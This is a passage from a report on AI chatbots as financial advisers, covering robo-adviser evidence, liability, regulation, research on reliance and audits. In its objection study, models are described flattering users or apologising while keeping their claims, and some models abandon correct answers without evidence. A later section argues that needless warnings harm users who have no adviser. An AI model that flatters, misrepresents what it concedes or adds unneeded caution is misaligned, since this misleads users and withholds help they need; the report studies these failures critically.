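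Stricter rules can also leave fewer people with an adviser. Britain banned commissions in 2012 and required advisers to have higher qualifications, and the number of advisers fell from about 40,000 in 2011 to 31,000 by January 2014. Linnainmaa, Melzer and colleagues (2023), in *Investor Protections and Stock Market Participation*, studied five Canadian provinces that tightened supervision. Households there used advisers less, held fewer mutual funds and kept more in cash. Reuter and Schoar put the fall in adviser use at 3 percentage points, from 35%, and the fall in fund ownership at 2.3 points. Many people who lost an adviser therefore seem to have stopped investing instead of investing on their own.

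### What robo-advisers achieved

Robo-advisers are the closest precedent for AI financial advice. These services ask clients about their age, goals and attitude to risk, then choose and manage a portfolio by formula. In the United States they register as investment advisers, so they have the same fiduciary duty as human ones. They also place the trades, while most chatbot users have to act on the advice themselves.

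*The diversification and welfare effects of robo-advising* (Rossi and Utkus, 2024) followed more than 55,000 people who had managed their own investments before joining Vanguard's robo-adviser between 2015 and 2017. The service is a hybrid, in which a human adviser explains the plan before the client signs up.

| Average portfolio | Before joining | After joining |
|---|---|---|
| In index funds | 46% | 81% |
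| In international funds | 11% | 31% |
| In cash | 19% | 2% |
| In shares | 56% | 59% |
| Yearly fund fees | 0.23% | 0.10% |

The ratio of return to risk improved by 16%, mostly because risk fell. Fund fees also fell, but the service itself charges up to 0.30% a year, so a client who paid the full rate would see total annual costs rise from 0.23% to 0.40%. Because clients chose to join, Rossi and Utkus call their results descriptive rather than causal, although the formula determined most of the portfolio changes. Utkus worked at Vanguard until 2020.

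These clients were fairly rich, with a median portfolio of about $408,000. Reher and Sokolinski (2024), in *Robo Advisors and Access to Wealth Management*, studied what happened when another robo-adviser, Wealthfront, cut its minimum investment from $5,000 to $500. The share of its clients from the second and third fifths of the US wealth distribution roughly doubled, from about 15% to 31%. The poorest fifth did not join in greater numbers, probably because even $500 was too much for them to invest.

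Reher and Sokolinski estimate that the new clients gained the equivalent of 0.8% more spending over their lifetimes. Clients over 55 gained 1.7%, while those under 35 gained 0.6%, in part because many younger clients would eventually have saved $5,000. The estimate is based on a model that compares robo-advised portfolios with those people manage themselves.

People have taken up chatbots for advice much faster than they took up robo-advisers. Choukhmane and colleagues suggest that robo-advisers may be less able to hold a personal conversation or offer emotional support. They also note that engineers designed robo-advisers to improve people's investments and chatbots to do almost anything. A robo-adviser's narrow job makes it easier to test and supervise, but Reuter and Schoar warn that firms could still build a conflict of interest into a formula too complex for clients or regulators to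 understand.

### Who pays when a chatbot is wrong

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the best-known ruling on a chatbot's advice, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia found the airline negligent and ordered it to pay about C$650 in damages. The chatbot on the airline's website had wrongly told a passenger that travelers could claim a bereavement discount after buying a full-price ticket. The tribunal rejected the idea that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

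The ruling makes it hard for a company to disown a chatbot that describes the company's own prices. It is less helpful to someone who asks ChatGPT about a pension. The tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts, and OpenAI doesn't sell the pension and tells users in its terms not to treat answers as a substitute for professional advice. The 2025 terms for US users also limited its liability for most claims to $100 or what the user had paid in the past year, whichever was larger. For someone on the $96-a-year Go plan, the limit would be $100, compared with a median settlement of $40,000 for misconduct by human advisers. Courts don't always enforce such limits, but the limits discourage people from suing.

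Under a directive that EU countries must apply from 9 December 2026, software counts as a product, and its maker can be liable for a defect even if it wasn't careless. The directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial losses. If courts treat a bad answer as a defect, someone harmed by a chatbot's answer about medication might have a claim, but someone who lost money on a pension would not.

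US courts will face similar questions. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, following Florida in June, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). Among other things, they allege that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice and that OpenAI misled the public about its safety. OpenAI says it has strong protections for young users and wants to work with states on industry-wide rules.

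### When an answer counts as regulated advice

Financial regulators supervise only some recommendations about money. Whether their rules cover a chatbot's answer depends on how specific and personal the answer is, and on who provides it.

| Place | What the law regulates | What usually falls outside |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Advice about securities, given as a business and for payment | Impersonal newsletters, and advice about budgeting or debt |
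| United Kingdom | Advice to an investor on the merits of buying or selling a particular investment | General guidance, such as how an ISA works |
| European Union | A personal recommendation to make a transaction in a financial instrument | General information, and recommendations addressed to the public |

If David Kendrick asks a chatbot how a Roth IRA works, the answer counts as information in all three places. If he uploads his financial records and asks which fund to buy, and the chatbot names one, its answer looks much more like regulated advice. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the US Supreme Court let an unregistered publisher sell investment newsletters because their advice was impersonal, whereas a reply based on Kendrick's records is personal. But the chatbot's provider sells a general-purpose service and doesn't present itself as an investment adviser, so it is unclear whether the company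 is in the advice business.

The rules are clearer when a licensed firm gives its clients a chatbot. FINRA, the body that oversees US brokers, reminded firms in 2024 that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology. ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, wrote that year that a firm's management remains responsible for decisions whether people or AI tools make them. Kendrick could therefore get the same recommendation from his broker's chatbot and from ChatGPT, but have regulatory protection only when he uses the broker's.

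Regulators have been less consistent about conflicts of interest. In 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed that brokers and advisers eliminate or neutralise conflicts in technology that steers investors, but withdrew the proposal in 2025. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority has concentrated on access. Its rules for "targeted support", published in December 2025, let authorised firms suggest products to groups of people in similar situations without giving each person full individual advice.

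The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that don't count as financial advisers, because it has a general power over unfair and deceptive practices. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, as CBS News reports in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. This power is more useful against false promises, such as claiming that ads never affect answers when they do, than against honest but poor advice.

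### Limited authority for an AI in Utah

Utah has given an AI some of a doctor's authority. In a pilot that began on 5 October 2026, an AI from the company Nolla Health can prescribe acne treatment without a doctor's visit (Becker's Hospital Review, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, 2026). The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a physician reviews the AI's decisions after it makes them. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample.

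This resembles how hospitals give junior doctors more independence as senior doctors see more of their work. It also bases the AI's authority on its record at the task it will perform, which is much better evidence than an exam score.

The staged review is likely to catch common errors but can easily miss rare ones. If the AI made a serious mistake with one patient in 100, the chance of seeing none would be about 37% after 100 patients (0.99¹⁰⁰) and less than 1% after 500. If the rate were one in 1,000, the chance of seeing none would still be about 61% after 500 patients. Restricting the AI to mild treatments makes missing rare errors more acceptable, because an error with a skin cream is unlikely to do lasting harm.

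A similar scheme for financial advice would be harder to design. A physician can judge an acne prescription within minutes, but someone reviewing pension advice could check the tax rules and fees, not how the investments will turn out. A regulator could still start with narrow tasks that have checkable answers, such as calculating how much someone can contribute to a retirement account.

### Comparing the two

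AI's clearest advantages are that it costs little and will answer question after question at any hour. Researchers can also test AI far more thoroughly than human advisers, as Born and colleagues did with its salary advice. To test human advisers, Mullainathan and colleagues had to train people and send them to one office after another, whereas a regulator could describe the same portfolios to a chatbot thousands of times in an afternoon.

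The main advantage of human advisers is accountability. Clients can sue them, and regulators can end their careers. This matters most for harm that clients notice, such as theft. It did little about the high fees in the Canadian data, which broke no rule. The ability to sue is still valuable to someone who loses a large sum through one bad recommendation.

Human advisers can also know things about a client that never reach a chatbot, such as a spouse's obvious discomfort with a plan. The study of Canadian advisers by Foerster and colleagues suggests that many make little use of what they know. LLMs, by contrast, seem to change their advice too much when a client gives a different answer about risk. An adviser who had met the same client every year for a decade would have good reason to ignore a sudden change in that answer, though the Canadian advisers may simply have paid little attention.

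Another advantage of human advisers is that they make different mistakes, but only on some questions. Canadian advisers disagreed widely about how much to put in risky assets, so a second opinion would have been informative. But they overwhelmingly favoured expensive active funds, and a client who consulted five of them might have heard the same bad recommendation five times. AI models share errors too, and a few of them supply advice to far more people than any human adviser could.

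### The right comparison for people without an adviser

Reuter and Schoar argue that researchers should judge whether advice harms clients by comparing it with what those clients would have done without it. Suppose that, after inflation, $10,000 grows by 1% a year in cash and 5% a year in cheap index funds. An adviser puts the client into expensive funds that, like those in the Canadian data, return 3 percentage points less than the index, or 2% a year.

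| What happens to $10,000 | Yearly growth | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| The client has no advice and keeps it in cash | 1% | $12,200 |
| The client follows the adviser into expensive funds | 2% | $14,900 |
| The client buys cheap index funds | 5% | $26,500 |

The client ends up $2,700 better off with the adviser than in cash, but $11,600 worse off than in index funds. Taking away a poor adviser can therefore hurt someone who wouldn't invest without one, as seems to have happened in Canada. But a chatbot that got this client into a cheap index fund would do much better than the adviser, provided the client followed the advice and didn't sell in the next crash.

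A good default can sometimes replace advice. Reuter and Schoar describe a retirement plan for Oregon's universities in which brokers helped inexperienced savers take more investment risk than similar savers who had no broker. The plan later offered new members target date funds, which automatically move savings out of shares as retirement approaches. These funds carried about as much risk as the brokers' portfolios and earned more after fees. An employer that chooses a sensible default may therefore help its staff more than an adviser or a chatbot could.

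In the JD Power survey that WLRN reports, the largest group of people who ask AI about money was "overextended", meaning slightly over budget and carrying some debt, so investment returns aren't the main concern for many of them. Robo-advisers did not reach the poorest fifth, and few human advisers can make a living from clients with nothing to invest. Sharon Bloodworth, who runs an advisory firm in Minnesota and Florida, told NPR, which produced WLRN's story, that AI is wrong more often than right in her experience. But she sees it as a chance to offer planning to people who can't get it from a human.

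Without a chatbot, someone behind on rent may turn to a search engine, a relative or a payday lender. They may also be able to get help from a charity's free debt counsellor, who can negotiate with creditors on their behalf, but they haven't heard of the service. A chatbot could be much better than the search engine, relative or lender and still do harm if it keeps the person from finding the counsellor.

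## Making reliance follow reliability

People without an adviser can lose out by following a chatbot's bad advice or by ignoring its good advice. A remedy for one mistake can easily make the other more common, so researchers measure them separately.

### Two ways to go wrong

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two measures. Both compare a person's first answer with the AI's advice and the person's final answer:

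- The switching rate covers cases where the person was first wrong and the AI was right. It is the share in which the person switched to the right answer.
- The holding rate covers cases where the person was first right and the AI was wrong. It is the share in which the person held firm.

Schemmer and colleagues use "relative AI reliance" for how often people switch to the AI's answer when it is right and their own first answer was wrong. They use "relative self-reliance" for how often people keep their first answer when it was right and the AI is wrong. The first answer, given before seeing the AI's advice, matters because someone who ends up agreeing with the AI may have thought the same all along.

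Suppose Anna answers 100 questions about pensions. In 40 cases she is wrong at first and the chatbot is right, and she switches to its answer in 36 of them, a rate of 0.9. In another 20 she is right at first and the chatbot is wrong, and she keeps her answer in only 4, a rate of 0.2. She benefits from most of the good advice but rarely rejects the bad. In the remaining 40 cases the advice makes no difference, because she and the chatbot are both right (30 cases) or both wrong (10).

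Anna's accuracy rises from 50% to 70%, which looks like a success. Ben starts with the same answers, but he switches in 24 of the 40 cases where the chatbot corrects him and keeps his answer in 16 of the 20 where it contradicts a right one, so he also reaches 70%. Their results would differ on a subject the chatbot handles badly. There, it might correct them in only 20 cases, contradict a right answer in 30, and agree with a right answer in another 20.

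| | Alone | Chatbot right 70% of the time | Chatbot right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna (switches 0.9, holds 0.2) | 50% | 70% | 44% |
| Ben (switches 0.6, holds 0.8) | 50% | 70% | 56% |

The sum of the two rates is a rough measure of judgement. Someone who followed advice at random would follow bad advice as often as good, so their rates would add up to 1. Anna's add up to 1.1 and Ben's to 1.4, while a perfect judge's would add up to 2. A remedy that only makes people more cautious raises one rate and lowers the other, so the total stays about the same.

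*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem despite a rise in average accuracy. In the study, 46 physicians answered questions about skin disease, then saw an AI's answer with its sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 71% to 83%, but while they corrected 110 wrong answers, they also abandoned 23 right ones. When they thought a source supported the AI's answer, they switched to it in 77% of cases where it was right and they were wrong, but kept their own answer in only 35% of cases where they were right and the AI was wrong. When they thought no source supported it, those figures were 34% and 92%. The figures for keeping a right answer rest on only 48 decisions, and physicians who already found the AI's answer plausible may have been more likely to think its sources supported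 it.

Both measures need a right answer, and *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) points out that personal and moral questions may not have one. The measures therefore work for tax advice but not for advice on whether to lend money to a brother.

### Stating uncertainty

If people knew which answers were doubtful, they could check those and accept the rest. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026), 192 people answered eight hard medical questions with help from an AI that was wrong on half of them. Some saw one uncertainty score for the whole answer, some a score for each step of the reasoning, and some the doubtful words highlighted.

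None of these improved accuracy. Highlighting raised agreement with the AI's right answers from 83% to 89% and with its wrong ones from 52% to 57%. Scores for each step made people check less, reducing the share of questions on which they opened a link from 56% to 32%. The researchers didn't record first answers, so they couldn't calculate the two rates.

The quality of the scores may be the reason, since they came from the model itself and models often assign high confidence to wrong answers. Expressing uncertainty in plain words may work better. Villavicencio and colleagues describe earlier research in which "I'm not sure, but..." made people rely less on wrong answers, while an impersonal statement of uncertainty had less effect.

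An AI can also decline to advise when it is unsure. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, had 455 people make eight personal finance decisions. The AI withheld advice from some participants on two decisions, then gave everyone sound advice on the last two. Among people who rated their own financial skills highly, withholding advice earlier raised acceptance of the final advice from 38% to 53%. Among the rest, acceptance fell from 73% to 68%, which could be due to chance.

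The advice in this experiment was always sound, so the results can't show whether withholding advice helps people resist bad advice. The researchers told participants that the AI spoke up when its input would help, but chose at random when it stayed silent. The results suggest a risk in withholding advice, because confident people became more willing to follow an AI that was no more accurate than before.

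### Explanations and sources

Explanations tend to make people follow more good advice without helping them reject more bad advice. Schemmer and colleagues had 199 people judge whether hotel reviews were fake, with advice from an AI that was wrong half the time. Without explanations, people whose first answer was wrong switched to the AI's correct answer 30% of the time. People whose first answer was right switched to the AI's wrong answer 28% of the time, so they showed hardly any ability to tell good advice from bad. When the AI highlighted the words behind its verdict, people switched to correct answers more often, 39% of the time. They also switched to wrong answers 31% of the time, an increase small enough to be chance.

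Mishra, Holstein and colleagues found the same pattern in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a study of 240 people who judged whether used cars were overpriced. Explanations raised the share of right advice that people followed from 70% to 75%, but hardly changed the share of wrong advice they rejected (40% and 38%). In another version, showing separate AI verdicts based on the photos and on the car's specifications also raised the share of right advice that people followed, but lowered the share of wrong advice they rejected from 42% to 36%. People found the advice more convincing when the two verdicts agreed, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that agreement didn't make the advice more likely to be right.

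Deferring more to the AI still helped here. Participants judged 62 to 67% of the cars correctly, depending on the version, and would have scored 75% by following the AI every time. When they overruled it, they were wrong about two-thirds of the time. The same explanations would do harm if they came from an AI less accurate than its users.

Explanations seem to do more to prevent over-reliance on AI when they are easy to check. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only if checking them took less effort than solving the problem. Sources can make checking easier. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an experiment in which explanations alone made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, but people relied less on wrong answers when sources were provided.

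However, people have to want to check the AI's claims. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who used the underlying evidence tended to trust the AI less, and one participant explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". A link to the tax office's website may therefore mostly help users who are already suspicious.

### Answering first

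People who write down their own answer before asking a chatbot get a warning whenever it disagrees. In the earlier example, the user is right 60% of the time and the chatbot 80% of the time, with independent errors. On 100 yes-or-no questions, they will disagree 44 times, and the chatbot will be wrong in 12 of those. In another 8 cases both will be wrong, so the user will get no warning. If the user takes all 44 disagreements to an accountant who is always right, their accuracy will be 92%. If they can't check, they would do better to follow the chatbot every time.

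According to *AI Watchdog*, designs that make people commit to an answer or wait for the advice reduce over-reliance more reliably than explanations do, at least in one-off decisions. But three such designs failed in a study of 373 people who judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. People also tend to like these designs less (*Is That Clear?*, 2026), which gives providers a reason not to use them.

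Answering a question before seeing AI advice offers limited protection, even when everyone does it. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024), 400 people answered hard reasoning questions from a law school entrance test and estimated the number of beans in a jar. They then saw advice from GPT-4o, much of it deliberately bad, and answered again. Some got ordinary advice, while others got advice with a warning, with uncertain words highlighted, or with the final answer left out so they had to work it out.

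| Advice | Reasoning: switching rate | Reasoning: holding rate | Estimates: switching rate | Estimates: holding rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.91 | 0.15 |
| With a warning | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.91 | 0.22 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.93 | 0.23 |
| Final answer left out | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.43 |

For the estimates, any movement towards the advice counts as switching. The holding rates also include people who kept one wrong answer instead of adopting another.

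Leaving out the answer helped people resist bad advice on both tasks, but on the estimates it also made them ignore much more good advice. It also nearly doubled the time people spent on the estimation advice, relative to their first attempt. Highlighting made people keep their answers more often on the reasoning questions. They also seemed to switch to right answers less often, though that drop could be due to chance.

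### General warnings

Bo and colleagues warned people to verify the information and adapt it to their own problem. The warning added little time and was the only change that improved both rates on the reasoning questions. The evidence is weak, though, because the study made 36 comparisons with ordinary advice, and chance could easily produce one result this strong. The warning did not clearly change the balance between the two rates on the estimates. Bo and colleagues also expect people to start ignoring a warning they see every time.

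A warning that appears on every answer doesn't distinguish wrong answers from right ones, so it can help only by prompting people to check. It may not change how much they trust AI. In a British trial with about 5,000 people, described in BIT's *AI chatbots in public services* (2023), participants looked up information about rent and health on government web pages. Of those who had a full-page chatbot, 59% considered AI trustworthy, whether or not the chatbot mentioned AI's risks, compared with 46% of those without a chatbot. The trial measured trust in AI generally, so people who saw the warning may still have treated particular answers with more care.

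### Second opinions and the case against

A second chatbot may share the first one's errors, and people can also misuse its opinion. Mishra and colleagues cite a study in which a second opinion that disagreed with an AI made people rely on the AI less, whether or not the AI was right. Agreement can also mislead people. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered questions with help from AI systems. When one AI confirmed a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt correct advice 64.5% of the time. Someone who asks one chatbot after another until one agrees with them risks the same mistake.

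Users can also ask a chatbot to argue against its own recommendation, which may help them catch errors. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), people who saw arguments were more accurate when the model's guess was wrong, but their overall accuracy didn't improve, so they may also have turned down good advice.

Counterarguments can also change people's minds when there is no error to correct. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) found that they could reverse judgements about moral dilemmas with no right answer, especially when people were unsure. Considering counterarguments takes effort. After making group decisions with an AI devil's advocate, one participant in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) would rather not use it if the outcome would be the same, because "it's better to use less energy".

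Asking which facts would change the recommendation is probably more useful than asking for a debate, because the user can check facts, though none of these experiments compared the two.

The clearest improvement in both directions came from the money and immediate feedback in Shaw and Nave's puzzles, and few personal decisions offer either.

### When the user objects

Users often test an answer by objecting to it, which is useful only if the chatbot concedes for good reasons. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, with 2,310 scripted objections. The objections ranged from "I don't think that's quite right" to "That's completely false" and contained no new evidence.

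The models kept their original claim in 65% of replies, softened it in 18%, dropped it in 15% and replaced it with another in under 2%. Two human annotators often disagreed about whether a claim had been kept or softened, but the models clearly kept some version of it most of the time. Yet they apologised, praised the user or otherwise sided with the user in 85% of replies. Even when they apologised outright, they kept the original claim 59% of the time, so a user who reads "I apologise" as an admission of error will often be mistaken.

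Models also differ in how readily they give way. GPT-5.2 dropped its claim in 0.8% of replies, while a small DeepSeek model did so in 40%. On the factual questions, about 96% of first answers were right, so dropping a claim there was usually a mistake. The study had no similar accuracy check for advice. Ideally, a model would change its answer only in response to a good objection, but the study tested only objections without evidence. To learn something from objecting, a user can therefore supply a fact, such as a second pension, and see whether the answer changes for a reason they can follow.

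When asked for advice, models often responded to objections by referring the user to someone else, such as a doctor or financial adviser. They did so in 57% of replies about health, 49% about law and 33% about finance.

### What developers promise

Anthropic's constitution for Claude accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, but someone who wants to improve their own skills should get a different kind of help. Claude can offer emotional support while encouraging people to have other sources of it. The constitution also asks Claude to give honest opinions even when they are unwelcome, avoid manipulation and encourage independent thinking. It accepts that people can trust sources they can't check themselves, such as a good doctor, provided that the source is reliable and their trust responds to how reliable it is.

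OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, also rules out flattery and steering users towards a hidden agenda. A 2025 revision discourages behaviour that could isolate users or make them emotionally reliant on the model. The spec ranks a confident answer above a hedged one if the answer is right, and below it if the answer is wrong. Under the spec, models answering legal, medical and financial questions should give useful information but not regulated advice, and suggest a professional where appropriate.

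These rules help only to the extent that companies succeed in following them. Anthropic grades guidance conversations for sycophancy, which checks whether Claude was frank but not whether users relied on it appropriately. A developer could measure that by asking volunteers for their answers before and after they consult the model, and could then publish both rates for each subject.

### Testing and auditing from outside

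Independent tests by subject would give users better evidence than a developer's promises. Each test needs many questions, because a score of 80% has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way on 15 questions, compared with about 4 points on 400. The questions should also leave out the details that ordinary people leave out, and testers should repeat the tests when the model changes.

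Auditors could test for undisclosed interests the way researchers test for bias, by changing only the sponsor named in the chatbot's instructions and comparing the answers. With 2,000 answers for each version, the margin of error on the difference would be at most about 3 percentage points, small enough to detect a 5-point tilt. The auditor would need access to the system prompt, and the test would miss a preference built in during training unless the auditor could also compare the model with an earlier version.

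### Who pays for caution

Warnings and extra steps may mostly burden people who have no other adviser. A user with an accountant can follow a suggestion to consult a professional, but a user without one is left only with more doubt. The harm also depends on how much people know. Suppose a chatbot is right 80% of the time, with errors independent of the user's. Suppose also that a warning makes all users 20 percentage points less likely to switch to the chatbot's answer when it is right and they are wrong, and 20 points more likely to keep their own answer when they are right and it is wrong. The warning then lowers accuracy for users who would be right less than 80% of the time on their own, and raises it for users who would be right more often than that.

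| User's accuracy alone | Good advice newly refused, per 100 questions | Bad advice newly resisted | Change in right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 6.4 | 2.4 | 4 fewer |
| 90% | 1.6 | 3.6 | 2 more |

The same caution helps experts but harms novices. Wolczynski and colleagues found some evidence of a similar divide: withholding advice made confident people more receptive and may have made less confident people less so.

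Some mistakes, however, do more damage than others. For the less knowledgeable user in the table, the warning would still be worthwhile if following a piece of bad advice did more than about 2.7 times as much damage as refusing a piece of good advice. That is plausible for an irreversible pension transfer but not for a question about budgeting, which is a reason to save warnings for decisions that are hard to undo.

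Developers can also make chatbots cautious in ways that give the user something to act on. A chatbot can ask about a missing fact instead of adding a disclaimer, or direct someone behind on rent to a free debt counsellor instead of an adviser they can't afford. Outside tests and audits require no effort from the user, and if they lead developers to fix errors, the people least able to spot those errors would benefit most.
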